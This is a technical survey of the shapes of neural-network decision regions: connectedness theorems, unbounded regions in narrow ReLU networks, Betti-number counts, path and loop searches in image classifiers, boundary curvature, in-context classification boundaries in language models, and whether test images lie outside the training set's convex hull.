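The condition as stated fails for layers wider than the input. Four leaky ReLU units that receive *x*, −*x*, *y* and −*y* can compute the scores |*x*| + *y* − 1 for blue and *y* for red. The score pairs in which blue is higher fill a half-plane, which is connected, but the inputs classified as blue are those with |*x*| > 1, which form two separate regions.

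The limit on width in the 2018 theorem can't be raised even by one unit. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units on points in a square, with the blue points in separate clusters. With two hidden units, the decision boundary was roughly one straight line, but a network with three produced separate blue regions.

### A bridge a hundred units away

A network with two leaky ReLU units can fit the four-point example, with blue at (±1.5, 0) and red at (0, ±0.5). Let σ have slope 0.1 for negative numbers, and let the network predict blue where

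$$\sigma(x + ey - 1) + \sigma(-x + ey - 1) > 0$$

The sum is 0.25 at both blue points whatever the value of *e*. At the red points it is negative for every *e* between −2 and 2, so all of these networks fit the data.

When *e* = 0, neither unit depends on *y*. One unit's weights are the negatives of the other's, so the weight matrix does not have full rank and the theorem does not apply. The blue region, |*x*| > 11/9 (about 1.22), consists of two half-planes with an infinite red strip between them.

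Now let *e* = 0.01. The weight matrix has full rank, and the blue region has to be connected. Working through the cases, an input is red when

$$|x| < \frac{11}{9}\left(1 - \frac{y}{100}\right)$$

The red region is now a very narrow wedge that opens downwards from a tip at (0, 100). Everything above the tip is blue, and this area forms the bridge. Any path between the two blue training points that stays in the blue region has to go over the tip, so it is more than 200 units long. Almost nothing has changed near the data. The scores at the training points move by at most 0.001, and the boundary moves by about 0.006 at the height of the red points.

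A grid reaching 50 units in each direction would show two blue regions for this network, although the whole plane has only one. The measure in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) also counts regions only within a chosen subset of the inputs.

The tip of the wedge is at height 1/*e*, so it is at 1 when *e* = 1, at a million when *e* is a millionth, and below the data when *e* is negative. Each training point gets the same label from all of these networks. The theorem guarantees a bridge for every nonzero *e*, but it doesn't determine where the bridge runs.

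The bridge also has little effect on the labels far out along rays from the origin. With *e* = 0, only the two vertical rays stay red. With *e* = 0.01, the ray pointing straight up eventually turns blue, while the rays within 0.7 degrees of straight down, about 0.4% of all directions, stay red.

Nguyen and colleagues call the full-rank condition weak, because lower-rank matrices make up a zero fraction of all matrices, and noise in the data and in training makes an exactly low-rank result very unlikely. They trained a network on a similar task, with blue on both sides of red, for which the hidden layer with *e* = 0 would have been ideal. The learned weights had full rank, and the blue region was connected. But the example above shows that weights that only just have full rank can put the bridge so far away that the blue region is effectively disconnected for any input of interest.

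### A bridge close to the data

A bridge between two parts of a decision region can also run close to the data. Nguyen and colleagues rotated an image of a handwritten 1 by different angles. They labelled the images within 5 degrees of upright red, and those leaning 15 to 20 degrees to either side blue. The correct blue region therefore has two separate parts, with the red images between them.

They trained a leaky ReLU network with one hidden layer of 784 units, as many as there are pixels in each image. It made no errors on the training images and its weights had full rank, so its blue region was connected. To find a connecting path, they looked for an image that was very similar to a red one but that the network labelled blue, and drew straight lines from it to a blue image on each side. The network labelled all 10,000 steps they checked along each line blue with high confidence. Many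 of these images looked like red ones to a human.

They found a similar path on the ordinary ten-digit MNIST task with a network of 200 hidden units. The path joined two different-looking 5s and passed through an altered 4 that the network classified as a 5.

Nguyen and colleagues use these results to argue against simple, low-capacity networks as a defence against misleading images. If the true regions are separate and the network can't separate them, it has to mislabel some path between them, and an attacker can use that path. They recommend at least one layer wider than the input.

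The first part of this argument follows from the theorem, but the recommendation has less support because the digit experiments include no wider network for comparison. A wider network can keep the regions apart but need not, and even separate regions can extend close to images of another class. The theorem guarantees that some path exists, but the four-point example shows that it could have been far from any digit. The evidence for a path near the red images comes from the search.

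### Narrow networks cannot enclose a region

A separate result, on whether a region can be bounded, does cover the ReLU. It has three independent proofs, according to Grigsby and Lindsey's *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements and the Topological Expressiveness* (2020). The proof by Hanin and Sellke covers only the ReLU, while those by Johnson and by Beise and colleagues cover a large class of activation functions.

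Grigsby and Lindsey's result covers ReLU networks with *d* ≥ 2 inputs, a single output score and at most *d* units in each hidden layer. For any threshold between the two labels, each decision region is either empty or unbounded, and so is the boundary. Beise and colleagues proved that every connected piece of every region is unbounded, provided the output layer also has at most *d* units. The limit on the output layer is needed because, with four labels in the plane, even a network without hidden layers can confine one label to a triangle.

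For two labels, one can show this by following a path from any point of a region to infinity without leaving the region. If every unit is on at the starting point, the score is affine nearby, so it stays constant in some direction. The path follows that direction until a unit switches off, or forever if none does.

Once a unit is off, the walk follows an off unit in the earliest layer that has one, so all the layers before it are fully on. Because this layer has at most *d* units, the walk can continue in a way that keeps lowering the unit's input without changing the inputs to the other units in its layer. The unit still outputs zero, so the label stays the same. If a unit in an earlier layer switches off along the way, the walk follows that unit instead. This can happen at most once per layer, so the last leg of the walk never ends. If some layer's weights are not invertible, the walk can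 move in a direction that doesn't change that layer's output. Beise and colleagues use the same fact about switched-off units in their proof.

A disconnected decision region can still satisfy the unboundedness theorem, as in the ReLU counterexample above, where both pieces extend to infinity. In the previous section, a Gaussian classifier with a small negative constant put the two blue training points on separate bounded islands. A ReLU network with two units in each hidden layer can't do this, however many layers it has.

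One extra unit per layer makes a large difference. *Implicit Hypersurface Approximation Capacity in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites a proof that deep ReLU networks of width *d* + 1 can approximate any continuous real-valued function on a closed, bounded domain. But Grigsby and Lindsey proved that if a network has only one hidden layer of that width, each of its decision regions has at most one bounded piece, for all but finitely many thresholds.

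In the plane, this layer has three units and so three straight creases. A bounded blue piece must contain a point where two creases cross, because the score reaches its highest value within the piece at a crossing. There are at most three crossings, and each pair is joined by a segment of a crease. The score is affine along that segment, so if it is above the threshold at both ends, it is above the threshold in between. Any two crossings in blue therefore belong to the same blue piece, so the two Gaussian islands would need at least four units in one hidden layer, or a second layer.

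Beise and colleagues tested the limit with data on two concentric spheres, each with its own label, in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. They used ReLU networks with 1, 2 or 10 layers and trained each design 100 times. Networks of width *d* never classified all the test points correctly. Networks of width *d* + 1 sometimes did, though some designs in 8 and 20 dimensions failed every time. The failures at width *d* + 1 must come from training, because the theorem allows networks of that width to succeed.

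The limit had no visible effect on real images. Beise and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and handwritten letters, and reached 100% accuracy on the training images with widths far below the number of pixels. Under the theorem, networks this narrow cannot surround one class on all sides, but fitting these training images evidently doesn't require that. Images of digits vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so a region has plenty of room to extend to infinity without meeting any data. Beise and colleagues left open whether a similar limit applies to that smaller number of dimensions.

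### Counting pieces and holes

For wider networks, researchers have asked how many pieces and holes a region can have. Betti numbers count these: β₀ is the number of connected pieces, β₁ the number of holes like the one in a ring, and β₂ the number of enclosed cavities like the inside of a hollow ball. The red region surrounding two blue islands has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 2. Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, call the full list of these numbers the network's topological expressivity.

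Depth greatly increases the number of separate pieces a decision region can have. The ten-layer zigzag network from the section on piecewise-linear boundaries has one input and four units in each layer. Its output has 4¹⁰ segments, half of them rising and half falling, so it exceeds 0.5 on 524,288 separate intervals. A single hidden layer with the same total of 40 units produces at most 41 segments. Its score can cross the decision threshold at most once on each segment, so a label has at most 21 separate intervals.

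Ergen and Grillo extended this to any number of inputs and to holes of every kind. In their construction, the early layers repeatedly fold a cube onto itself, so that a huge number of small cubes all land on the same full-sized one. The last hidden layer then cuts a pattern of shells into that cube, and unfolding copies the pattern into every small cube. The number of pieces is at least of the order of

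$$M^d\, n_L, \qquad M = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} 2\left\lfloor \frac{n_\ell}{2d} \right\rfloor$$

where *L* is the number of hidden layers and $n_\ell$ their widths. The product makes the count grow exponentially with depth. This proves a conjecture by Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018) about the number of pieces. Bianchini and Scarselli (2014) had earlier found an exponential gap between deep and shallow networks with sigmoid-type units, but for the sum of all the Betti numbers.

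A decision region can't have more connected pieces than the network has linear pieces, because the inputs with a given label form a convex set inside each linear piece. For a fixed number of layers and inputs, the number of linear pieces grows only polynomially with width. Ergen and Grillo proved similar limits for holes. Two hidden layers can still produce any number of connected pieces and holes if they are wide enough.

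These results describe what a network can represent. Ergen and Grillo chose the weights by hand, and every hidden layer in their construction has at least twice as many units as there are inputs. They also showed that the decision region has at least as many pieces and holes after small changes to the weights, so the example doesn't depend on exact values. But this doesn't make training on ordinary data likely to produce such weights. The folding takes place inside a fixed cube, and the formula does not describe the labels outside it.

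*Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2026) applies Betti numbers to a network's set of outputs instead of its decision regions, so they can be used for tasks without a decision boundary, such as predicting numerical values. The main result is that ReLU networks of a stated size can produce a connected output set with any chosen numbers of holes. This result doesn't apply to decision regions, because an output set can have holes when no decision region does.

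### Looking for holes in trained classifiers

Earlier experiments on trained image classifiers looked for paths between images with the same label, and Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) then looked for holes in the decision regions in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A disc has this property, but a ring doesn't, because a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point without crossing the hole.

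Researchers took four images to which a classifier gave the same label and joined them into a loop, using paths that kept that label. Their program then tried to fill the loop with a surface that stayed inside the region of images with that label. It built the surface from four-sided patches and checked the label at sample points. When a patch failed the check, the program divided it into four smaller ones and moved any new corners with a different label back into the region.

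The program filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. As a check, Swaminathan and Akgün ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill loops around the hole whenever the hole's radius was at least the test's resolution, about half a grey level per pixel.

They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100. The program filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in the untrained ones. The other 643 loops reached the program's limit on subdivision, which doesn't prove that there was a hole. Training is also not the only difference between the two groups, because the untrained networks' scores had to be adjusted to keep them from giving almost every image the same label.

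The program checks labels only at sample points, so it can miss a small hole. The surfaces may also include inputs that are not valid images, because their pixel values are not restricted to the normal range. Loops also detect only one kind of hole. In the plane, a loop in a blue region cannot shrink to a point if it surrounds a red island, but in three or more dimensions it can slide over the island and then shrink. An image classifier could therefore pass this test on every loop and still have islands of other labels within each region.

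## What the regions of trained networks look like

Nguyen and colleagues' theorem guarantees connected decision regions only for certain narrow networks. Most image classifiers use ReLU or have layers wider than their input, so only experiments can show whether their regions are connected. The results seem to conflict. Searches for paths between images with the same label almost always succeed, which suggests large connected regions, but two-dimensional slices of some networks show regions broken into many fragments.

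### Searching for paths

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for paths that connect two images without leaving a classification region of CaffeNet, an early network for classifying ImageNet photographs. Their program takes two images with the same label and checks the midpoint of the straight line between them. If the midpoint has another label, the program makes the smallest change that restores the right one. It then samples points along the two segments joining the midpoint to the images. If any sample has the wrong label, the program repeats the procedure on each segment.

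The experiment used three kinds of image pairs, with 1,000 of each. The first image was always an ordinary held-out photograph. The second was another ordinary held-out photograph, a photograph from a different class altered slightly until the network gave it the first image's label, or a random image altered in the same way. The program found a path for every pair, and the paths were close to straight.

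The chance that two random photographs with the same label lie in the same piece of that label's region is at most the share of the label's photographs in the largest piece. A thousand successes in a thousand trials put that chance above 99.7%, at the 95% confidence level. The largest piece therefore contains, on average, at least 99.7% of a label's photographs, provided the program's samples didn't miss a gap. Pieces that contain no photographs don't affect this figure.

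The results for random images are more informative about inputs outside the data. If small isolated patches of every label were scattered among these images, altering a random image to get a chosen label would often produce an image in one of those patches, and the search would fail. The search never failed, but this may be because the method of altering images reaches some parts of a region more readily than others.

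A failed search would have been hard to interpret. In the previous section's four-point example, a leaky ReLU network produced two blue areas that meet only above the tip of a red wedge, 100 units up. Starting from the two blue training points, the program would move their midpoint to the edge of the wedge, about 1.2 units away. Each further round could gain at most 0.015 units of height, so the program would need more than 6,000 rounds to reach the tip and would miss the connection if it gave up earlier.

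### Straight lines and star-shaped regions

CaffeNet's regions appear from the search to be connected, but they are not convex. A random mixture of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually lost it. The 80% figure is for single points on the line between two photographs, which is a weaker test than requiring the whole line to keep the label.

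In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested whether the whole line between two images stays in one class's region. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes, using 200 wavelet coefficients that summarise each image instead of its pixels. The network's activation function is smooth, and they used a bound on its slope to decide how closely to space their checks along each line. Of the lines between correctly classified ships in the test set, 89% stayed in the ship region. The least-connected ship had such lines to 220 others, and paths of one or more such lines joined every pair.

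The last result follows from the other two. If the ships formed two groups and every line between the groups left the region, each group would contain at least 221 ships, since every ship has at least 220 neighbours. The test set contains 1,000 ships, so at least 34% of all pairs would have one ship in each group. Only 11% of the lines left the region, so the ships cannot be divided this way.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that the ship region is star-shaped, but their figures don't establish this. A star-shaped region has a centre, a point joined directly to every other point in the region, and they don't identify one. The average would be 89% even if every ship were joined directly to only 89% of the others, and then no ship would be a centre. A ship joined directly to all the others still might not be a centre of the whole region, because the region also contains inputs that look nothing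 like the ships tested.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence of star-like structure. It describes a program that starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves in steps towards a target image, such as a terrier. From each step, the program removes the component that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and it adds a small correction that raises this confidence. The final image looks like the terrier, but the network confidently labels it a goose.

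The network also classified every point on the straight line from the original goose to this final image as a goose with high confidence, although the program's own route could bend. Confidence dropped quickly just beyond the end of the line. Balasubramanian and colleagues tried every pairing of five images from different ImageNet classes and found similar results for an ordinary network and one trained to resist misleading images. Each source image is therefore the centre of a star whose many arms reach almost to images of other classes.

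Balasubramanian and colleagues call this a star-like substructure, which is more accurate than calling the whole region star-shaped. The program built every endpoint by moving away from the centre, so it favoured points that could be reached from there. For a point in the goose region found another way, the straight line to the same goose might not stay inside the region.

### Why paths are easy to find in high dimension

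In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for paths between images along which the network's loss stays below 0.001. This is stricter than requiring a shared label, because the network must be at least 99.9% confident in that label. They took two images that met this condition, found the point with the highest loss on the straight line between them, and moved it perpendicular to the line until its loss was low enough. They then drew straight lines from the adjusted point to the two images.

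In GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, one such detour was enough to connect two ordinary photographs. The largest change to any pixel was between 1% and 5% of the largest pixel value, so the adjusted point looked almost the same. Paths from a photograph to a doctored image of another class needed several detours. Across 5,000 pairs, the highest loss along the straight line exceeded the higher of the two endpoint losses by a median of 0.47 between photographs, and by 5.30 between a photograph and a doctored image.

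Vrabel and colleagues also found a path in an untrained network. They constructed two synthetic inputs to which a randomly initialised ResNet-18 gave the same label with high confidence. After two rounds of detours, a path of four straight segments joined the inputs and met their condition throughout. Finding a path therefore doesn't show that training connected the region. Filling a loop with a surface seems a more demanding test, since Swaminathan and Akgün's program often failed to do so in untrained networks but never in trained ones.

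Vrabel and colleagues use percolation theory to explain why paths are so common. In a simplified version of their argument, the input space is divided into small cubes, and each cube gets one of ten labels at random. In the plane, a square shares its sides with four others, and on average only 0.4 of them have its label, so a path through squares with the same label soon ends. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, a cube has 6,144 neighbours, of which about 614 share its label. A path can continue in so many directions that almost any two cubes with the same label are connected.

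This argument assumes that neighbouring cubes get independent labels, which is false for a neural network. Vrabel and colleagues therefore present their connectivity claim as a conjecture. They expect the regions of real networks to be even better connected, because nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs.

The random cubes also show that finding paths between points reveals little about islands. The chance that none of a cube's 6,144 neighbours shares its label is 0.9 to the power 6,144, or about 10⁻²⁸¹. But dividing each pixel's range into ten steps gives 10³⁰⁷² cubes, so more than 10²⁷⁰⁰ of them are isolated. Someone who drew random pairs of points and looked for paths between them would practically never land on an isolated cube.

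### How curved the boundary is

Fawzi and colleagues also measured the curvature of the boundary close to images. For each image, they found the nearest boundary point *z*. If *F* is the difference between the scores of the two labels that meet there, the curvature at *z* in a direction *v* along the boundary is

$$\kappa(z, v) = \frac{v^\top H\, v}{\|v\|^2\,\|\nabla F(z)\|}$$

The vector ∇*F* holds the first derivatives of *F*, and the matrix *H* holds its second derivatives. With *d* inputs, the boundary has *d* − 1 perpendicular principal directions, and the curvatures in those directions describe how it bends near the point.

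They calculated these curvatures near 1,000 held-out images for LeNet and NiN, two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most were close to zero, so the boundary was nearly flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. The average curvature also tended to have one sign near ordinary images and the opposite sign near images altered just enough to change their label. The paper's text contradicts one of its tables on which sign goes with which kind of image, so the direction of the bend is unclear.

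Fawzi and colleagues identified 200 directions in which the boundary was strongly curved near a sample of 100 training images, and found that it was also curved in these same few directions near new images. Noise in these directions changed far more labels than noise in the others. They also measured what share of the length of a change to an image lay in these directions. For LeNet, the share was 0.64 for changes designed to mislead the network, 0.25 for random noise and 0.10 for the difference between two photographs. A straight line from one photograph to another therefore mostly avoids the curved directions, which helps explain why the label so often stays the same along it.

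A boundary can be nearly flat at each point and still bend a good deal over a long distance, which may be why Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found boundaries "far from linear". They drew lines between pairs of boundary points. If the boundary were flat, the two labels would have equal scores along the whole line, but often they did not. With a curvature of 0.01, a boundary departs from a straight line 20 units long by about half a unit at the middle. One of their images was only 0.178 units from the boundary, so a departure of that size can easily change a label.

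The formula also needs care with ReLU networks, because the second derivatives of their scores are zero inside every linear piece and undefined on the creases between pieces. For such a network, curvature is meaningful only as the change in slope over a distance that spans several creases. All of these curvatures come from boundary points close to images, so the boundary may bend differently elsewhere.

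### Slices through three images

A picture of the decision regions can show what lies between images as well as whether a path joins them. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues drew such pictures for networks trained on CIFAR-10 in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). They took three images at random and recorded the network's label at 2,500 points on the plane through them. The points filled a rectangle extending slightly beyond the images, so at most about a third of it lay inside the triangle formed by the images.

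They first used these slices to compare networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights. The table gives the average share of points that received the same label in two training runs with a standard training algorithm.

| Network | Same label in two runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
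| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18 networks that each classify 95.3% of the test images correctly must agree on at least 90.6% of those images. They agreed on only 83.7% of points in the slices. The random starting weights therefore affect the labels of points between and around images more than the labels of the images themselves. Convolutional networks had similar regions to each other, and the widest network tested had the most reproducible regions.

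Somepalli and colleagues then counted the separate regions in each slice and averaged the count over 1,000 sets of three images. They varied the width of ResNet-18 and gave 20% of the training images a wrong label. The count peaked at about a sixth of the standard width, near the interpolation threshold, where a network first becomes large enough to fit almost all of its training data. Test error also peaked there, and two training runs at that width produced noticeably different regions. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer regions, which varied less between runs. With correct labels, the peak was smaller and occurred in slightly narrower networks.

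Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the fragments near the threshold come from unstable training and are not needed to fit the data. Each mislabelled image could need a separate region, but the wider networks fitted nearly all the wrong labels with fewer regions. Beyond the threshold, the distance from a mislabelled image to the edge of its region also grew with width, while test error fell.

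A slice can show more regions than the full space contains, because pieces that look separate in the slice may meet outside it. Points joined within one region of a slice are also joined in the full space. In the four-point example, the Gaussian classifier with a constant of +0.05 has one connected blue region around a red oval. The horizontal line through the origin has two separate blue parts, while the line two units higher is entirely blue. The fragmented slices are therefore compatible with the successful path searches, because a small detour out of the plane may join the fragments.

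In planes drawn through images of random pixels, by contrast, Somepalli and colleagues found that the labels were nearly uniform. One DenseNet labelled all such images as birds, and a vision transformer labelled them as frogs or cars. To explain this, the researchers proved that if a network's output changes slowly enough with its input, almost all random-pixel images in a high-dimensional space get nearly the same output.

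For CIFAR-10 images, the theorem gives a very strong guarantee when the slope of the output is at most 0.018 per unit of distance. Trained networks are often much steeper. If the confidence in a label can fall from 100% to 50% within half a unit, the slope is at least 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the output for any random image is within 0.1 of the typical output. The uniform labels in noise were therefore observed in the networks tested, but the theorem explains them only for networks with much smaller slopes.

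### Language models that classify points

Language models can classify without further training if the prompt contains labelled examples. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models a list of two-dimensional points with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". They then asked for the label of every point on a 50 by 50 grid, one at a time, and coloured the grid by the answers. The models included GPT-4o and several versions of the openly available Llama.

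Given 128 examples of two classes that a straight line separates, all six models in the comparison produced irregular boundaries and fragmented regions. A support vector machine drew a smooth boundary on the same kind of task. Larger models and longer lists of examples tended to improve test accuracy but did not reliably remove the fragments. Reordering the examples or renaming the labels moved the boundary. Storing a model's weights with less precision changed the predicted labels mainly where the two classes were almost equally likely.

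The plane is the whole input space of the task, so these fragments are not an artefact of slicing. The model receives each point as text. The numbers 49 and 50 are neighbours on the grid but different strings of symbols, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat them alike. The grid covered only the range of the examples, so the experiment did not test the model outside that range.

Training can remove much of the irregularity. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on tasks with a straight boundary, and its boundaries also became smoother on tasks with curved boundaries and on tasks with three or four classes. Training it only on the examples in the prompt did not make its boundaries smoother. They also trained small transformers from scratch for this kind of task, and these produced smooth boundaries, so transformers do not always produce fragmented ones. All the large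 models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

A more recent paper, *Decision Potential Surface* (2025), extends the idea of a decision boundary to everything a language model can write. It defines the boundary as the set of prompts for which at least two responses tie for most probable. Finding such prompts directly is intractable because a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols allows about 10⁴⁷ responses ten symbols long. Prompts are also separate points, so "connected" is undefined for a region of prompts until someone specifies which prompts count as neighbours.

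### Measuring connectedness beyond the data

Whether a region is connected depends on how much of the input space we include, so any measurement of connectedness outside the data has to specify that. For images, the natural choice is the box of all combinations of valid pixel values.

A program could count the connected regions of a small ReLU network exactly. It would list the convex set that each label occupies in each linear piece, link the sets that touch and share a label, and count the resulting groups. Networks for images have far too many linear pieces for this.

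Liu (2020), in *Geometry and Topology of Deep Neural Networks' Decision Boundaries*, proposed a calculation that does not require finding the boundary. In the plane, someone who walks once around a closed curve turns through 360 degrees, whatever its shape. Adding up the curvature along all the boundaries and dividing by a full turn therefore counts the closed curves, except that the boundary of a hole turns the opposite way and counts as minus one. Liu rewrote this sum as an integral over the whole input domain and interprets the result as the number of separate pieces. The integral actually gives the number of pieces minus the number of holes, so his interpretation is correct only if no piece has a hole. The number of terms in the formula grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Liu left an efficient method for future work.

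Sampling is more practical. One could draw inputs from a stated source outside the data and try to connect each one, unaltered, to a training image with the same label by a path along which the label never changes. A bound on the network's slope would determine how far apart the checks along a path can be without missing a change of label. Random pixels would be a poor source, since if a network labels all noise as birds, the samples would test only its bird region. Shuffled photographs or images from unrelated collections might cover more labels. This method would estimate how many such inputs lie in the same connected piece of a region as training images with their label. It could not rule out separate pieces that the samples miss, and a failed search for a path would be inconclusive unless someone proved that every path crosses another label.

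## Whether ordinary test data is already outside

Most of the path searches in the previous section started from held-out photographs, which come from the same source as the training images. In 2021, Balestriero and colleagues and, separately, Roozbeh Yousefzadeh argued that classifiers extrapolate even on such photographs, because they had found nearly all test images outside the convex hull of the training set. If the hull is the right dividing line between inside and outside, the way a boundary continues beyond the training data affects ordinary test accuracy as well as the handling of strange inputs.

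### Testing whether a point is in the hull

Because the hull consists of weighted averages of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a program can test an input *x* by looking for suitable weights, without working out the shape of the hull, which would be hopeless for images. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh solved a least-squares problem for each test image:

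$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|x - \sum_i \alpha_i x_i\Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If the minimum is zero, *x* is in the hull. Otherwise the square root of the minimum is the distance from *x* to the hull, and the weights give the nearest point in the hull.

In the four-point example, the input (1, 0.5) is outside the hull. The closest weighted average of the training points is (0.9, 0.2), about 0.32 away, with weights of 0.6 on the blue point (1.5, 0) and 0.4 on the red point (0, 0.5). The line *x* + 3*y* = 2 separates the input from all the training points, because *x* + 3*y* is 2.5 at the input and at most 1.5 at the training points. Such a line, or a hyperplane in more dimensions, exists for every point outside the hull and for none inside it.

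Barbiero and colleagues call the test useless when the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, because a new point almost never belongs to the hull. For instance, the hull of three points in three-dimensional space is a flat triangle with no volume. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so this particular problem doesn't apply to it.

### How many examples a hull needs

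Even with more examples than dimensions, the convex hull of the training data may contain almost no new data. Suppose all the data follow a standard normal distribution in *d* dimensions, so that a typical point lies about √*d* from the centre. We can draw a hyperplane through a typical new point, at right angles to the line from the centre. If no training point lies beyond this hyperplane, the new point is outside the hull. The chance that a given training point lies beyond it is about the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √*d*. With *d* = 100, the chance of exceeding 10 is about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, so it would take about 10²³ training points to expect one beyond the hyperplane.

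Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, give the exact form of this result, which they credit to Pivovarov. As *d* grows, the share of the distribution inside the hull tends to 0 if the number of points stays below $e^{(1/2-\varepsilon)d}$, and to 1 if it stays above $e^{(1/2+\varepsilon)d}$, for any small fixed ε. At *d* = 100, $e^{d/2}$ is about 5 × 10²¹. This is only a rough estimate of the number of points needed, because the theorem describes a limit, but it is more than 10¹⁵ times the million or so training images in ImageNet.

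Researchers in this debate usually cite a theorem from *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988). It shows that when points are drawn uniformly from a *d*-dimensional ball, every one of them is probably a corner of their convex hull until the sample reaches roughly $2^{d/2}$ points, or about 10¹⁵ for *d* = 100. Balestriero and colleagues restate this as a different claim, that a new point probably falls inside the hull once the sample exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$ points.

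But at Bárány and Füredi's threshold, only about one of the 10¹⁵ points lies inside the hull of the others, and that point is unusually close to the centre. In a ball of radius 1, it takes roughly $(1-r^2)^{-d/2}$ draws for the hull to enclose a point at distance *r* from the centre, and roughly $r^{-d}$ draws to get a point that close to the centre. Both numbers equal $2^{d/2}$ at *r* ≈ 0.71, but most points are farther out, because nearly all the ball's volume is close to its surface. For a typical new point, Bonnet and colleagues prove a threshold of about $d^{d/2}$, which to leading order is 10¹⁰⁰ at *d* = 100. The mistake therefore makes Balestriero and colleagues' case look weaker than it is.

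### Measurements on images

Real images are neither Gaussian nor spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. In pixel space, they kept either a central patch of each image or a smoothed and shrunken copy, and increased its size up to 147 dimensions. The share of test images inside the hull of the training data fell exponentially as dimensions were added, and became negligible well before the size of a full image.

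They then turned to sets of 512 features. One set came from random linear combinations of the pixels and another from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. From each set they picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random and measured the percentage of test images inside the hull:

| Data set | Random combinations (10 / 20 / 30 features) | Trained ResNet-18 (10 / 20 / 30 features) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83 / 12 / 0 | 95 / 52 / 14 |
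| CIFAR | 89 / 41 / 15 | 92 / 21 / 0 |
| ImageNet | 81 / 48 / 22 | 90 / 26 / 1 |

These percentages are upper limits on the share of images inside the hull when all 512 features are used. If an image is a weighted average of training images in all 512 features, the same weights work for any 30 of them, so dropping features can move an image into the hull but never out of it.

The paper's abstract extends the result to any data set with more than 100 dimensions, which goes too far. The result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. In one of the paper's simulations, the data filled a flat four-dimensional subspace, and adding dimensions to the surrounding space made no difference. A curved data set can span many dimensions even if one number describes each point. In another simulation, the data followed a winding one-dimensional curve, and the number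 of examples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve spanned.

The first section's example of points on a circle showed that, even in two dimensions, new points can fall outside the hull of the training data because the data lies on a curve. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a version in which a small share ε of the probability lies inside the circle, so the hull of any finite sample contains at most ε of the probability.

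Yousefzadeh found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of its training set, both in pixels and in wavelet coefficients. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the test images were also outside the hull in a late layer with 4,096 outputs, and after the last pooling step reduced these to 64.

He also measured how far the test images lie outside the hull. The hull of the CIFAR-10 training images is 13,621 units across at its widest, where one unit is one grey level in one of an image's 3,072 numbers. In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) report that the test images' distances from the hull range from 1% to 27% of that width and average 10%. That average, about 1,360 units, corresponds to a typical change of 25 grey levels, out of 255, in every number of the image. It is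 nearly twice the distance between the two most similar training images (701), but less than a third of the average distance between two training images (4,838).

Yousefzadeh put images with shuffled pixels orders of magnitude farther from the hull than real test images. That can't be right, because the whole box of possible images measures only 14,133 units from corner to corner, about ten times the average distance from the hull for real test images. It is plausible that shuffled images are farther away, though, and this fits his description of the extrapolation to real test images as moderate.

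### From the hull to the boundary

Yousefzadeh concludes that a network's accuracy depends partly on how its decision boundaries extend beyond the convex hull of the training data. He adds that shaping these extensions well may require more parameters than the network needs to fit the data, together with the right training procedure. He illustrates this with two classes of points in the plane, separated by a wavy border. ReLU networks with up to 10 units could not separate the classes. Networks with 30 units could, and different training procedures gave them different boundaries both inside and outside the hull. Networks with 50 to 200 units had more separate pieces of boundary in both regions.

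The first part of the conclusion follows from the measurements, because if a test image is outside the hull, so is the part of the boundary that determines its label. The case for surplus parameters is weaker, because the illustration has no correct labels outside the hull to check the larger networks against. Flexibility lets a training procedure change how the boundary extends outside the hull, but a simple boundary can also extend correctly if the true one is simple.

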